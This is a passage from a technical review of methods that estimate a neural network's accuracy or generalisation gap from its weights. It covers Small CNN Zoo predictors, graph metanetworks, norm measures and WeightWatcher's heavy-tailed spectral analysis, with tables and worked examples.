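| Separate predictor per dataset kind | 0.956 | 0.965 | 0.959 |
| Same, unseen hyperparameters | 0.956 | 0.964 | 0.945 |
| One predictor for all datasets | 0.390 | 0.502 | 0.584 |
| Same, unseen hyperparameters | 0.384 | 0.487 | 0.527 |
| Same, unseen datasets | 0.338 | 0.464 | 0.555 |

The large fall in R² comes when one predictor has to cover all the datasets, even before it is tested on unseen ones. The range of gaps does not explain the fall, because the R² values come from the same networks in both cases. The linear predictor's mean absolute error also rises, from 2.0 points to 6.6. Yak and colleagues attribute this to the data. Loosely coiled spirals leave more room between the classes than tight ones, so a network trained on them has larger input margins however well it generalises. The same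 margin therefore corresponds to a different gap on each dataset. A linear fit with five inputs cannot tell 27 kinds of dataset apart, whereas Jiang and colleagues' fit had 20 inputs and covered only two datasets and two architectures.

The recurrent network's score falls only slightly further on datasets left out of the fit, from 0.584 to 0.555, with a mean absolute error of 5.6 points. It does much better than the linear predictor in all the pooled tests. The relation it learned holds beyond the datasets it was fitted on, though it explains only about half of the variance. However, the unseen datasets were still pairs of spirals, and the unseen architectures were still small fully connected networks. These changes are much smaller than moving from CIFAR-10 to a different kind of image, or from a convolutional network to a residual one.

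## Can a network's accuracy be learned from its weights alone?

Computing margins requires the training images, with a forward and a backward pass for each. Unterthiner and colleagues instead used predictors that estimate a network's test accuracy from its weights alone, which may be all that someone has after downloading a network. They concede that measuring accuracy on held-back labelled images would probably be a very strong competitor to this method, but their main aim was to learn about training from the structure of the weights.

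### The Small CNN Zoo

A predictor of this kind needs thousands of trained networks to learn from, so the networks have to be tiny. Each one in the Small CNN Zoo has three convolutional layers of 16 filters (small grids of weights that slide over the image). The network then averages each filter's output over the whole image, and a fully connected layer turns the 16 averages into ten class scores. The four layers have 160, 2,320, 2,320 and 170 weights, or 4,970 in total, including biases (constants that neurons add to their weighted sums).

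Unterthiner and colleagues trained this architecture on greyscale versions of four image datasets: MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (items of clothing), CIFAR-10 and SVHN (house numbers photographed from the street). For each dataset they drew 30,000 random settings of the optimiser, learning rate, weight decay, dropout, activation function, starting weights and share of the training images used (10%, 25%, 50% or 100%). They trained one network per setting, with one random seed, for 86 passes through its training data, whether or not it had finished learning. Discarding runs with numerical failures left 119,981 networks.

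These are weak classifiers. The best reach 56% test accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 78% on SVHN, and many do no better than guessing. They also don't overfit. Even those trained on a tenth of the images have nearly the same accuracy on training and test data.

### Fifty-six numbers per network

The most successful input to the predictors was a short summary of each layer. Unterthiner and colleagues computed the mean, variance, minimum, maximum and three quartiles of each layer's weights, and the same seven statistics for its biases. In the first convolutional layer, for example, these summarise 144 filter weights and 16 biases. The four layers together give 56 numbers.

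They fitted three kinds of regression to these numbers. The first is a weighted sum passed through the function $1/(1+e^{-z})$, which keeps the estimate between 0 and 1. The second, gradient boosting, adds up many small decision trees, each of which corrects the errors of the earlier ones. The third is a fully connected neural network. Each regression was trained on 15,000 networks from one dataset. They tried 1,000 configurations of each and tested the chosen one once on the remaining networks.

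The boosted trees reached an R² between 0.984 and 0.993 with the 56 statistics as input, and the neural network was almost as good. The weighted sum reached only 0.727 on CIFAR-10 and 0.920 on MNIST, so the relation between the statistics and accuracy is far from linear. The table gives the boosted trees' R² for test accuracy with different inputs.

| Input | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 | SVHN |
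|---|---|---|---|---|
| 56 per-layer statistics | 0.993 | 0.993 | 0.984 | 0.986 |
| All 4,970 weights | 0.988 | 0.989 | 0.970 | 0.971 |
| The last layer's 170 weights | 0.987 | 0.989 | 0.969 | 0.967 |
| 14 statistics of the last layer | 0.973 | 0.976 | 0.941 | 0.946 |
| 7 statistics of all weights together | 0.953 | 0.955 | 0.914 | 0.908 |
| Hyperparameters, no weights | 0.918 | 0.924 | 0.934 | 0.935 |
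| Learning rate only | 0.024 | 0.035 | 0.015 | 0.034 |

Regressions predict accuracy less well from the full list of weights than from the 56 statistics, even though the statistics are computed from those weights. Unterthiner and colleagues suggest that the regressions cannot learn to sort thousands of numbers, which finding a percentile requires, and that they need fewer examples to learn from a shorter input.

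The hyperparameter row is the relevant baseline, because the settings alone explain more than 90% of the variance. The published squared errors correspond to typical errors of about 3 percentage points from the hyperparameters and 1.5 from the weight statistics on CIFAR-10, and about 8.5 and 2.5 on MNIST. So the weights contain a good deal of information about how a run turned out beyond what its settings suggest.

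Unterthiner and colleagues looked for a simple rule behind the predictions and found no consistent one. In the CIFAR-10 networks, however, the range of the biases in the first and last layers often correlated with accuracy. All biases start at zero, so a wide range means that training has moved them. Among networks trained with the optimisers Adam and RMSProp, the largest bias in the last layer was below 0.1 in every network stuck near chance and above 0.1 in all the others. Part of the high R² therefore comes from distinguishing networks that learned something from those that did not, which is easier than ranking two working classifiers.

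### Other datasets and larger networks

To test transfer, Unterthiner and colleagues fitted the boosted trees to the networks of one dataset and applied them, unchanged, to those of another. The estimates themselves were off, since most MNIST networks exceed 60% accuracy and no CIFAR-10 network does. The rankings held up better, as Kendall's τ shows:

| Fitted on | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 | SVHN |
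|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.92 | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.73 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.70 | 0.92 | 0.77 | 0.65 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.93 | 0.75 |
| SVHN | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.74 | 0.85 |

When tested on a new dataset, the predictor orders 80% to 90% of pairs of networks correctly (τ from 0.60 to 0.80). However, the architecture and range of settings are the same for every dataset, so a sign of failed training on one is probably a sign of failed training on another.

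The harder test used DEMOGEN's CIFAR-10 residual networks. These have 32 layers, so they don't yield the same 56 statistics as the small CIFAR-10 networks. Unterthiner and colleagues therefore fitted the trees to the small networks' 14 last-layer statistics, which can be computed for both kinds of network, and used the trees to rank the residual networks, separately for each of three widths.

| Kendall's τ | Narrow | Medium | Wide |
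|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction and test accuracy | 0.28 | 0.59 | 0.32 |
| Prediction and training accuracy | 0.30 | 0.62 | 0.50 |
| Training accuracy and test accuracy | 0.83 | 0.77 | 0.64 |

The ranking is better than chance, but anyone who has the training accuracy can do much better by ranking the networks on that.

### What this means for the gap

These scores are for predicting accuracy, not the generalisation gap. Training and test accuracy are nearly equal in the zoo, so the gap is close to zero for every network, and a predictor that learned to estimate training accuracy would get about the same R² as one that learned to estimate test accuracy. Unterthiner and colleagues say that they don't know which of the two their predictor estimates. The residual networks do overfit, which makes the two easier to tell apart, and at all three widths the predictions agree better with training accuracy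 than with test accuracy. The difference is small for the narrow and medium networks and large for the wide ones. They take this as a hint that the predictor uses training accuracy as a shortcut.

They do not report a correlation with the gap itself, and there is reason to expect a poor one. Many DEMOGEN networks have a small gap only because they never fitted their training data. A predictor that tracks training accuracy would correctly give those networks a low estimate, but a network with a large gap could just as well receive one.

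### Neurons have no order

The list of 4,970 weights has an awkward property as an input. Consider a network with one hidden layer,

$$f(\mathbf x)=W_2\,\sigma(W_1\mathbf x+\mathbf b_1)+\mathbf b_2,$$

where $\sigma$ acts on each neuron separately. Let $P$ be a permutation matrix, which reorders the entries of a vector. Replace $W_1$ by $PW_1$, $\mathbf b_1$ by $P\mathbf b_1$ and $W_2$ by $W_2P^{\top}$. The hidden neurons now come in a different order, but each keeps its incoming and outgoing weights, and

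$$W_2P^{\top}\sigma\big(P(W_1\mathbf x+\mathbf b_1)\big)=W_2P^{\top}P\,\sigma(W_1\mathbf x+\mathbf b_1)=W_2\,\sigma(W_1\mathbf x+\mathbf b_1).$$

Reordering the filters in a layer, and the next layer's weights to match, leaves a network's output unchanged for every input. A network in the zoo has three layers of 16 filters, so it has $(16!)^3$, or about $9\times10^{39}$, equivalent lists of weights. A predictor that takes the raw list as input has to learn from examples that all of these have the same accuracy.

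Per-layer statistics ignore the order of the weights, so they cannot distinguish some networks that differ in accuracy. In *When Can a Rewiring Control Test LLM Weight Readers?* (2026), Kumar and Najan reordered the columns of the last weight matrix without reordering the layer before it, so that each hidden unit fed the outputs that another unit used to feed. This changed the accuracy of 49 out of 60 CIFAR-10 networks by at least half a point. The last layer's percentiles stayed the same, so a predictor based on them must predict the same accuracy as before. Predictors that take raw weights as input can also be insensitive to order. When Unterthiner and colleagues shuffled the weights within each convolutional layer, which generally destroys what a network computes, the estimates of their boosted trees moved by only 1.3 points on average. Such a predictor depends on the kinds of weights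 that training tends to produce in good networks, and hardly at all on what the network does with an image.

Later designs accept exactly the reorderings that preserve the function. Neural functional networks apply layers to weight matrices in which every entry follows the same rule. In simplified form,

$$W'_{ij}=a\,W_{ij}+b\,\overline W_{i\cdot}+c\,\overline W_{\cdot j}+d\,\overline W,$$

where the bars are averages over row $i$, over column $j$ and over the whole matrix, the coefficients are learned, and further terms bring in the neighbouring layers. Reordering the rows of $W$ reorders the rows of $W'$ in the same way. Averaging over all entries at the end gives a summary that the order cannot affect. The drawback is that these layers assume a fixed depth and width. *Dynamic Neural Graph Encoding of Inference Processes in Deep Weight Space* (2026) makes the point that they cannot process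 a collection of mixed architectures at all.

### One forward pass of a graph metanetwork

A metanetwork is a neural network that takes another network's weights as input. A graph metanetwork treats that network as a graph, with a node for every neuron and an edge for every weight. For a convolutional network, each filter becomes a node, so a network in the zoo has 59 nodes (one for the greyscale input, 48 for the filters and ten for the classes) and 688 edges. *Transferable Graph Metanetworks* (Ma, Dayan and colleagues, 2026) describes a simple version for fully connected networks.

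The pass starts by giving each node a list of numbers, called its feature, computed from its bias, and each edge a feature computed from its weight:

$$h_i=\psi_v(b_i),\qquad e_{ji}=\psi_e(W_{ij}).$$

Input nodes have no bias and start with a constant. Then come several rounds of what the field calls message passing. In each round, every node $i$ receives one message from each node $j$ in the layer before it and one from each node $k$ in the layer after it,

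$$m_{j\to i}=\psi_m(e_{ji},h_j),\qquad m_{i\leftarrow k}=\psi_m^{\leftarrow}(e_{ik},h_k),$$

and the node and edge features change to

$$h_i\leftarrow\psi_h\Big(h_i,\ \sum_j m_{j\to i},\ \sum_k m_{i\leftarrow k}\Big),\qquad e_{ji}\leftarrow\psi_u(e_{ji},h_j,h_i).$$

All updates use the values from before the round. After the last round the metanetwork adds up the nodes and turns the total into an estimate:

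$$\hat a=\rho\Big(\sum_i\psi_r(h_i)\Big).$$

Each $\psi$ is a small neural network, as is $\rho$. All nodes and edges share the same eight networks. Fitting them on a collection of trained networks is an ordinary regression.

A toy example with very simple functions shows the mechanism. The network has one input, two hidden neurons A and B, and one output. The weights from the input are 2 to A and −1 to B, and the weights to the output are 3 from A and 1 from B. The biases are 0.5 for A, 0 for B and 1 for the output. Each node's feature is a single number that starts at the node's bias, or at 1 for the input. A message is the weight times the sending node's feature, and each node adds its incoming messages to its own feature. The example leaves out backward messages and edge updates.

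| | Input | A | B | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| After round 1 | 1 | 2.5 | −1 | 2.5 |
| After round 2 | 1 | 4.5 | −2 | 9 |

In round 2, for example, the output node takes its own 2.5 and adds 3 × 2.5 from A and 1 × (−1) from B, which makes 9. The node values sum to 12.5, which $\rho$ would turn into an accuracy. Swapping A and B changes the flat list of weights from (2, −1, 3, 1) to (−1, 2, 1, 3), but it only swaps two columns of the table, so the total stays at 12.5. Versions used in practice also label each input and output node by its position, because swapping the cat and dog scores does change the classifier.

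### Scores on the zoo since 2020

Building in the symmetry has improved the scores on the zoo very little. The first column of the table below gives τ for the CIFAR-10 networks. Its scores, except the 2020 result, come from a comparison in *Interfaces and Modules* (Kozyra and Bronstein, 2026). The other columns come from *Quasi-Equivariant Metanetworks* (Tran, Guérand and colleagues, 2026), which used only the zoo's ReLU networks, then multiplied the incoming weights of hidden neurons by random factors of up to 10,000 and divided the outgoing weights to match. This rescaling leaves a ReLU network's outputs unchanged.

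| Input or model | CIFAR-10 networks | ReLU networks | ReLU networks, rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per-layer statistics | 0.93 | 0.915 | 0.516 |
| Neural functional, all neurons interchangeable | 0.922 | 0.920 | 0.884 |
| Neural functional, only hidden neurons interchangeable | 0.934 | 0.926 | 0.601 |
| Graph neural network | 0.931 | 0.897 | 0.851 |
| Graph metanetwork with scale symmetry (ScaleGMN) | 0.941 | | |
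| Kozyra and Bronstein's encoder | 0.933 | | |
| Tran and colleagues' model with scale symmetry | | 0.926 | 0.924 |

The best τ on the CIFAR-10 networks, 0.941, is about 0.01 above what boosted trees achieved with 56 numbers in 2020, though the two results may not come from the same split of the collection. The rescaling test does separate the methods, and it barely affects models with built-in scale symmetry. But ordinary training doesn't produce networks with neurons rescaled 10,000-fold, so the result is evidence more of robustness to deliberate manipulation than of better predictions in normal use.

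Another way around the symmetries is to run the network on a few inputs, called probes, and record its outputs. Probes need no labels, and the predictor can learn them along with its other parameters. In *Finite Probes Suffice* (2026), Sarangi, Sverdlov and colleagues proved that for smooth (analytic) activation functions such as tanh, $2q+1$ probes are enough to tell apart any two different functions that an architecture with $q$ weights can compute. For the zoo's tanh networks that would be 9,941 probes, far more than such methods use in practice. For ReLU networks no finite number is enough, because two networks can agree on every probe and still differ on other inputs.

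### Transformers, wider networks and reinforcement learning

Most recent work covers more than one small convolutional architecture. Tran and colleagues applied their method to two collections of small transformers, one trained to classify MNIST digits and the other to sort news articles by topic. The τ between predicted and true accuracy was 0.911 and 0.914, compared with 0.881 and 0.841 for predictions from per-layer statistics. When transformers with less than 80% accuracy were left out, τ fell only to 0.892 and 0.896, so the method can also rank networks that all work reasonably well.

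Kozyra and Bronstein tested their predictor on architectures it had not seen. They trained 1,200 image-classifying transformers on CIFAR-100, using 12 training recipes for each of 100 architectures, and kept all 12 networks of an architecture on the same side of the split. The predictor estimated each network's loss on groups of classes, for clean, blurred and noisy images, and was scored by τ within each architecture. On seven unseen architectures it reached 0.80, and the best other method reached 0.55. On eight more that were larger than any in the fitting set, with 2.8 to 9.1 million weights, it reached 0.75 against 0.58. The 12 recipes differ only in the learning rate and the share of training data, so a predictor could score well by detecting how much data a network was trained on. Each score also comes from a single training run of the predictor. Kozyra and Bronstein also ran the predictor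 on GPT-2 Medium, a language model with 355 million weights, but measured only whether the computation fits in memory.

Even predictors that accept networks of any size can do worse on networks wider than those they were trained on. In an appendix, Unterthiner and colleagues trained a predictor on fully connected CIFAR-10 networks with eight units per hidden layer. Its τ was 0.924 on other networks of that width, 0.757 at 16 units, 0.651 at 32 and 0.555 at 64. Ma and colleagues tested a much larger increase in width, training graph metanetworks on 8,000 convolutional networks with 16 filters per layer and testing them on networks with up to 512.

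At 512 filters, one standard graph metanetwork still ranked the networks well (τ = 0.761) but predicted their accuracies badly (R² = −1.45). One cause is that it sums over incoming messages, and this sum grows with the number of neurons. Copying every hidden neuron $k$ times and dividing its outgoing weights by $k$ gives a wider network with the same function. Ma and colleagues changed the metanetwork so that its estimate stays the same under this operation, mainly by replacing sums with averages and multiplying each weight by the width of the layer it comes from. R² rose to 0.714, while τ remained about the same at 0.756.

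Those scores are for networks trained under μP, a scheme that adjusts the starting weights and learning rates to the width so that training proceeds similarly at every size. With PyTorch's default scaling, another standard version failed on ranking as well as on size, even with the averaging. A more restricted design, in which the weights enter only through matrix multiplication, improved the results under both schemes, but its scores stayed nearly constant across widths only under μP. Judging a large network from small ones therefore requires knowing how its training was scaled.

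Simpler methods can fail entirely on networks with an activation function that was not in the fitting data. Kumar and Najan took 60 MNIST and 60 CIFAR-10 networks from another public collection, with four activation functions, and fitted a linear regression on per-layer norms, percentiles and singular values. When they left one activation function out of the fit and predicted the accuracy of its networks, the mean absolute error on CIFAR-10 was 19.4 points, while guessing the average accuracy would have given 15.3. The regression also did worse than the average on MNIST. With random splits, it beat the average on CIFAR-10, with an error of 7.5 points against 12.2, but not on MNIST. Sixty networks per dataset is a small sample, and boosted trees might do better, but the zoo's high scores all come from predictors fitted on networks with both of its activation functions.

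Moulin, Elbers and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging weights signals*, applied the approach to reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by trial and error to collect reward. They trained each agent in one maze (the MiniGrid environment) or on 20 levels of a platform game (CoinRun), then predicted the average reward it would earn in new levels. A neural network that received per-layer statistics reached a correlation of 0.885 with the true reward on MiniGrid and 0.568 on CoinRun. A convolutional network that read the weights as an image did better on MiniGrid (0.941) and worse on CoinRun (0.423). As with the zoo, the predicted quantity was performance on new data, not the generalisation gap.

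Moulin and colleagues then froze the predictor and added its estimate to the agent's training objective, so that each update pushed the weights towards a higher predicted reward in unseen levels. In both games, 30 agents trained this way earned more reward in unseen levels, on average, than 30 trained normally. Part of the advantage may come from tuning, because the researchers tried several strengths for the extra term and kept the one that most improved the reward in unseen levels.

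## Can the weights of a single network be read without a trained predictor?

Unterthiner and colleagues' boosted trees had to learn from 15,000 trained networks before they could estimate the accuracy of another one. Some measures instead use a fixed formula to compute a number from one network's weights, and that number should be smaller for better networks.

### Norms and rescaling

The simplest measures of this kind are norms, which express the size of a weight matrix. One is the spectral norm, which Bartlett and colleagues used to normalise output margins. Another is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared weights. Learning theory combines the layers by multiplying their norms, which is the same as adding the logarithms:

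$$C=\prod_{l=1}^{L}\lVert W_l\rVert,\qquad \log C=\sum_{l=1}^{L}\log\lVert W_l\rVert .$$

A small product limits how sharply the outputs can change with the input, so theory associates it with a small gap.

Norms also change under the rescaling of ReLU layers that normalised margins are designed to cancel. Take a network with two inputs, two hidden ReLU neurons and one output,

$$f(x_1,x_2)=\max(0,x_1)+\max(0,x_2),\qquad W_1=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix},\quad W_2=\begin{pmatrix}1&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

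The spectral norms of $W_1$ and $W_2$ are 1 and 1.41. Multiplying $W_1$ by 10 and dividing $W_2$ by 10 leaves the function $f$ unchanged but changes the norms to 10 and 0.14. Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Dahlqvist (2026) prove more generally, in *Data-Free Metrics Don't Work*, that rescaling can push the norm of a layer in such a network above or below any chosen value.

They add that averaging over the layers doesn't help, which is true for an average of norms but not for the average of log norms that most of the studies use. In the example, the product of the two norms is 1.41 before and after, because the factors of 10 and 1/10 cancel. To change the product, one has to rescale a single neuron. Multiplying only the first row of $W_1$ by 10 and dividing only the first entry of $W_2$ by 10 leaves the function unchanged, but the norms become 10 and 1.005, and their product rises to 10.05.

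Rescaling doesn't change measures based on paths. A path is a route from an input to the output, and its value is the product of the weights along it. The path through the first neuron has the value 1 both before rescaling (1 × 1) and after it (10 × 0.1). *Path-SGD* (2015) uses path values in training, and *A Rescaling-Invariant Lipschitz Bound Based on Path-Metrics for Modern ReLU Network Parameterizations* (2024) uses them to bound how far the outputs of two networks with the same architecture can differ. A norm that changes under rescaling can't be what makes a network generalise, because the network's outputs stay the same. Such a norm may still track accuracy among normally trained networks, which rarely have such lopsided weights.

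### The eigenvalues of a layer

Charles Martin and Michael Mahoney look at the shape of a layer's spectrum as well as its size. Their theory, heavy-tailed self-regularisation, borrows from statistical physics, and an open-source program called WeightWatcher does the calculations. For a layer with an $N\times M$ weight matrix $W$, where $N\ge M$, the first step is to form the correlation matrix and find its $M$ eigenvalues:

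$$X=\frac1N W^{\top}W,\qquad X\mathbf v_i=\lambda_i\mathbf v_i .$$

Each eigenvalue is the squared stretching factor of $W$ in one direction, divided by $N$. If the weights were independent random numbers with variance $\sigma^2$, nearly all the eigenvalues of a large matrix would lie in the range given by the Marchenko–Pastur law,

$$\sigma^2\big(1-\sqrt{M/N}\big)^2\le\lambda\le\sigma^2\big(1+\sqrt{M/N}\big)^2 .$$

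For a 2,000 × 500 layer with variance 1, this range runs from 0.25 to 2.25. Training introduces correlations between the weights, which push some eigenvalues past the upper edge. In well-trained networks, according to the theory, the histogram of eigenvalues develops a long tail that follows a power law, $\rho(\lambda)\propto\lambda^{-\alpha}$, between some $\lambda_{\min}$ and the largest eigenvalue $\lambda_{\max}$. A smaller α means a heavier tail. The standard estimate from the $k$ eigenvalues above $\lambda_{\min}$ is

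$$\alpha=1+\frac{k}{\sum_{i=1}^{k}\ln(\lambda_i/\lambda_{\min})},$$

and WeightWatcher chooses the $\lambda_{\min}$ that gives the closest fit.

Suppose $\lambda_{\min}=1$ and the eigenvalues above it are 1.25, 1.6, 2 and 4. (Real layers have hundreds.) Their logarithms add up to 2.77, so α = 1 + 4/2.77 = 2.44. A second layer with the same $\lambda_{\min}$ and eigenvalues of 1.1, 1.2, 1.3 and 1.4 above it has a much lighter tail, and its α is 5.56. Multiplying all of a layer's weights by 10 makes every eigenvalue 100 times larger but doesn't change their ratios, so α stays the same.

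For a whole network, one can take the plain average of α over the layers or weight each α by the logarithm of the largest eigenvalue:

$$\bar\alpha=\frac1L\sum_{l=1}^{L}\alpha_l,\qquad \hat\alpha=\frac1L\sum_{l=1}^{L}\alpha_l\log\lambda_{\max,l}.$$

With base-10 logarithms, the weighted α of the two example layers is (2.44 × 0.60 + 5.56 × 0.15)/2 = 1.14. The weighting makes the measure sensitive to rescaling again. If the layers are adjacent ReLU layers, multiplying the first by 10 and dividing the second by 10 lowers the weighted α to −1.98 without changing any output. The unweighted average stays the same under this rescaling, but it changes when neurons are rescaled one at a time, because that alters the ratios between eigenvalues.

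Users of the method disagree about which values of α are good. *Predicting Privacy Leakage from Weight Spectral Density* (2026) treats layers between 2 and 4 as well regularised, those below 2 as overfitted and those above 4 as under-trained. The developers of the Bielik language model ran WeightWatcher on successive versions of it during its later training. Their *Bielik 11B v2 Technical Report* (2025) gives the good range as 2 to 6. In *Spectral Signatures of Large Language Models*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) estimate α from the upper half of the eigenvalues and interpret it in the opposite direction, with larger values tending to indicate over-trained layers.

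### Hundreds of downloaded networks

Martin and Mahoney (2019), in *Heavy-Tailed Universality Predicts Trends in Test Accuracies*, found that a smaller weighted α went with better accuracy in nearly every family of networks they examined. Martin, Peng and Mahoney (2021) ran a larger test in *Predicting trends in the quality of state-of-the-art neural networks*. They drew on a pool of more than 500 public vision models and about 100 language models, computed the measures from the weights without any training or data, and compared them with the test accuracies that the publishers had reported. They did not have training accuracies, so their results are about test accuracy, not the generalisation gap.

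The table gives the R² of a straight line fitted to each measure within a series of ImageNet classifiers that share a basic design. The α-norm is the logarithm of $\sum_i\lambda_i^{\alpha}$, averaged over layers.

| Series | Networks | Frobenius norm | Spectral norm | Weighted α | α-norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG | 6 | 0.88 | 0.98 | 0.92 | 0.96 |
| ResNet | 5 | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.96 | 0.90 |
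| ResNet, larger set | 19 | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.89 | 0.88 |
| DenseNet | 4 | 0.93 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.97 |

A fitted line has two coefficients, so a high R² on four to six networks is weak evidence, especially when the networks differ mainly in depth and the deeper ones are more accurate. In the more informative series of 19 networks, the typical error was 1.8 percentage points for the weighted α, 2.4 for the Frobenius norm and 2.8 for the spectral norm.

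The weighted α had a higher R² than the spectral norm in 18 of the 27 combinations of architecture and dataset in the study's supplement. The gap was sometimes wide, as for ShuffleNet on ImageNet, where the R² values were 0.80 and 0.06. But on VGG networks, the weighted α's R² fell from 0.92 to 0.27 when the series grew from 6 networks to 12, while the spectral norm still had 0.75. On ResNets trained to recognise bird species, the weighted α had an R² of 0.08 and ranked the networks in slightly the wrong order, while both norms had about 0.95. The selection of networks also favours the measures somewhat. Martin and colleagues removed two networks as outliers after looking at the plots, and dropped a whole series that showed no trend with the norms. Their summary over 108 networks leaves out architectures where the correlation with test error was not positive.

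The measures did worse on language models. OpenAI's first GPT and its successor GPT2-small have the same number of layers, but OpenAI trained GPT2-small on more and better data, so all four measures should be smaller for GPT2-small. Instead, all four were larger. Its weighted α was 9.62, against 7.01 for GPT. Martin and colleagues trace this to some layers of GPT with unusually small norms, which make a poorly trained network look good. The plain α separated the two models, since some GPT layers had values as high as 12 and no GPT2-small layer was above 6.

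The result reverses for the larger GPT-2 models. The weighted α falls from 9.74 to 7.67 to 7.17 as the models grow and improve, but the plain average hardly changes (3.82, 3.97 and 3.81). So neither measure ranks the models correctly in both comparisons, and a user would have to know beforehand whether the models were all well trained to choose between them. Martin and colleagues also advise caution in comparing very different architectures, because the way α varies across layers depends on the design.

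### Depth and regularisation

Martin and Mahoney (2021), in *Post-mortem on a deep learning contest*, found a reason to combine size and shape. They analysed about 150 image classifiers from the public data of the 2020 competition, grouped by depth. Within each group, the networks differ in settings such as batch size, dropout and weight decay. Nearly all the networks fit their training data, so the results for test accuracy also apply to the generalisation gap.

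Within each group, the plain α was smaller for more accurate networks, as the theory predicts. The spectral norm either showed no clear trend or was larger for more accurate networks, the opposite of what norm-based bounds suggest. Pooling all depths of the networks trained on SVHN reversed both trends, so that α rose with accuracy and the norm fell. This is a case of Simpson's paradox, in which a trend within every subgroup disappears or reverses in the combined data. The norm followed the effect of depth and α followed the effect of the training settings, so their product can predict accuracy where either one alone fails. In a mixed set of networks, α alone can therefore rank them in the wrong order.

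### Are the tails power laws, and do they matter?

Many distributions look straight on logarithmic axes, which is the usual visual sign of a power law. *Random matrix analysis of deep neural network weight matrices* (2022) tested power-law fits on dense layers of AlexNet, VGG19 and other networks. The test rejected a power law if its p-value was below 0.05 or if a version with an exponential cut-off fitted significantly better. Only the third dense layer of AlexNet passed. Martin and Mahoney regard the exact form of the tail as less important, and use α as a summary of its shape. That is reasonable for ranking networks, but it weakens the case for any particular range of good α values.

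Mason-Williams and colleagues challenge the link between α and accuracy. They trained 100 fully connected networks with six weight matrices on MNIST, reaching an average test accuracy of 96.8%. The average α of each layer was between 3.8 and 4.8. They then replaced one layer at a time with either its initial weights or new random weights. Restoring the initial weights of the fourth layer reduced accuracy by only 1.4 points, although α often moved far outside the range of 2 to 6. New random weights reduced accuracy to about chance whichever layer they replaced, yet the values of α looked much the same as before. The average Kendall's τ between α and accuracy was −0.035. A good α can also occur by chance, as 17% of 10,000 untrained 512 × 512 layers had an α between 2 and 6.

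Mason-Williams and colleagues found the same in larger models. In GPT-2 and a vision transformer, they could often randomise a layer with little effect on performance, whatever its α became. This is strong evidence against judging a network by the α of one layer, but weaker evidence against using the average α across layers, because ordinary training doesn't produce a network with one random layer. A high α could also be correctly marking a random layer as untrained, even though the network doesn't need that layer.

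In another experiment, they trained networks while holding the singular values of every layer fixed, so that α stayed within 2 to 6, 10 to 12 or 18 to 20. Test accuracy was about the same for all three ranges, which suggests that a heavy tail isn't necessary for generalisation. But accuracy was only about 90%, roughly what a linear classifier reaches on MNIST, so very good networks may still need one. The researchers suggest that trained networks tend to have similar values of α partly because they start from similar random weights, since networks that started with a higher α generally ended with a higher one.

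Mahoney and other researchers have meanwhile tried to supply the missing theory. Wilson, Hodgkinson and colleagues (2026), in *Why Heavy-Tailed Weight Spectra Predict Model Quality*, concede that the earlier measures lacked a rigorous justification. They start from the marginal likelihood, which is the probability that a model gives to its training data after averaging over possible weights, and show that under certain assumptions one can compute it from the last layer alone. Apart from a constant, the negative logarithm comes to

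$$\frac12\log\frac{\text{arithmetic mean of the }\lambda_i}{\text{geometric mean of the }\lambda_i},$$

where the $\lambda_i$ are the eigenvalues of the last layer's $W^{\top}W$, and a lower value is better. If they are 1, 4 and 16, the means are 7 and 4 and the value is 0.28. If all the eigenvalues are equal, it is 0.

Wilson and colleagues report strong correlations with test accuracy for ImageNet classifiers and for two families of language models, Pythia and Qwen3.5. The derivation assumes a squared-error loss and a network that fits its training data exactly, and they acknowledge that large language models often don't fit their training data exactly. The constant also cancels only between models trained on the same dataset.

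### Language models and overfitting

With larger collections of language models, researchers have gone back to using reference models. Zhang and colleagues record α for every weight matrix of a model, layer by layer, and estimate its benchmark scores as a weighted average of the scores of the models with the most similar profiles, from a pool of up to 499. Llama-3.1 and Tulu-3, which was made from it by further training, have almost identical spectra, with α about 2.85, while Llama-2's is clearly different. The profile is therefore good for tracing a model's ancestry, but the method is little help in judging which of two descendants of one model is better, since further training can change the scores without changing the profile.

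Model size is a simple alternative to all of these measures. *Pretraining Shapes Spectral Structure* (2026) tries to predict how well models perform on data unlike their training data, within groups that share an architecture and a training method. Choosing the best spectral measure for each group gave an average absolute rank correlation of 0.824, against 0.686 for the number of weights. But this choice requires models whose robustness is already known. The best single measure for all groups reached 0.724, only slightly better than the number of weights.

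Work on overfitting comes closer to the generalisation gap itself. In grokking, a network fits its training data early, but its test accuracy rises only much later. Prakash and Martin (2026), in *Detecting overfitting in Neural Networks during long-horizon grokking using Random Matrix Theory*, kept training past that rise, until test accuracy fell again while training accuracy stayed high. To detect this overfitting from the weights, they randomise a weight matrix and compute its eigenvalues. Randomising destroys the learned correlations, so the eigenvalues should stay within the Marchenko–Pastur range. An eigenvalue well outside that range is a sign of a few abnormally large weights, and Martin's group calls it a correlation trap. *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking* (2026) also uses correlation traps, together with α, to detect overfitting.

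Prakash and Martin accept that a trap can be harmless or harmful, depending on how it lines up with the training data, so they add a score to tell the two apart. The ranking by this score matched the ranking from running the network on inputs like its training data. Suppressing the trap also improved generalisation more than an equally large edit to the largest weights, which suggests that the trap contributes to overfitting.

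## How does the topology of neuron activity predict the gap?

The measures so far use the size and shape of a network's weights, or the distance from its training images to a decision boundary. In another family of methods, researchers instead record which neurons respond alike when the training images pass through the network, and summarise the pattern using topology, the branch of mathematics that studies connectedness and holes.

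### A graph of neurons that respond alike

Pass $n$ training images through a trained network and write down every neuron's activation for every image. Each neuron then has a list of $n$ numbers. For two neurons $u$ and $v$ with average activations $\bar u$ and $\bar v$, the correlation and the distance are

$$\operatorname{corr}(u,v)=\frac{\sum_{i}(u_i-\bar u)(v_i-\bar v)}{\sqrt{\sum_i(u_i-\bar u)^2}\sqrt{\sum_i(v_i-\bar v)^2}},\qquad d(u,v)=1-|\operatorname{corr}(u,v)|.$$

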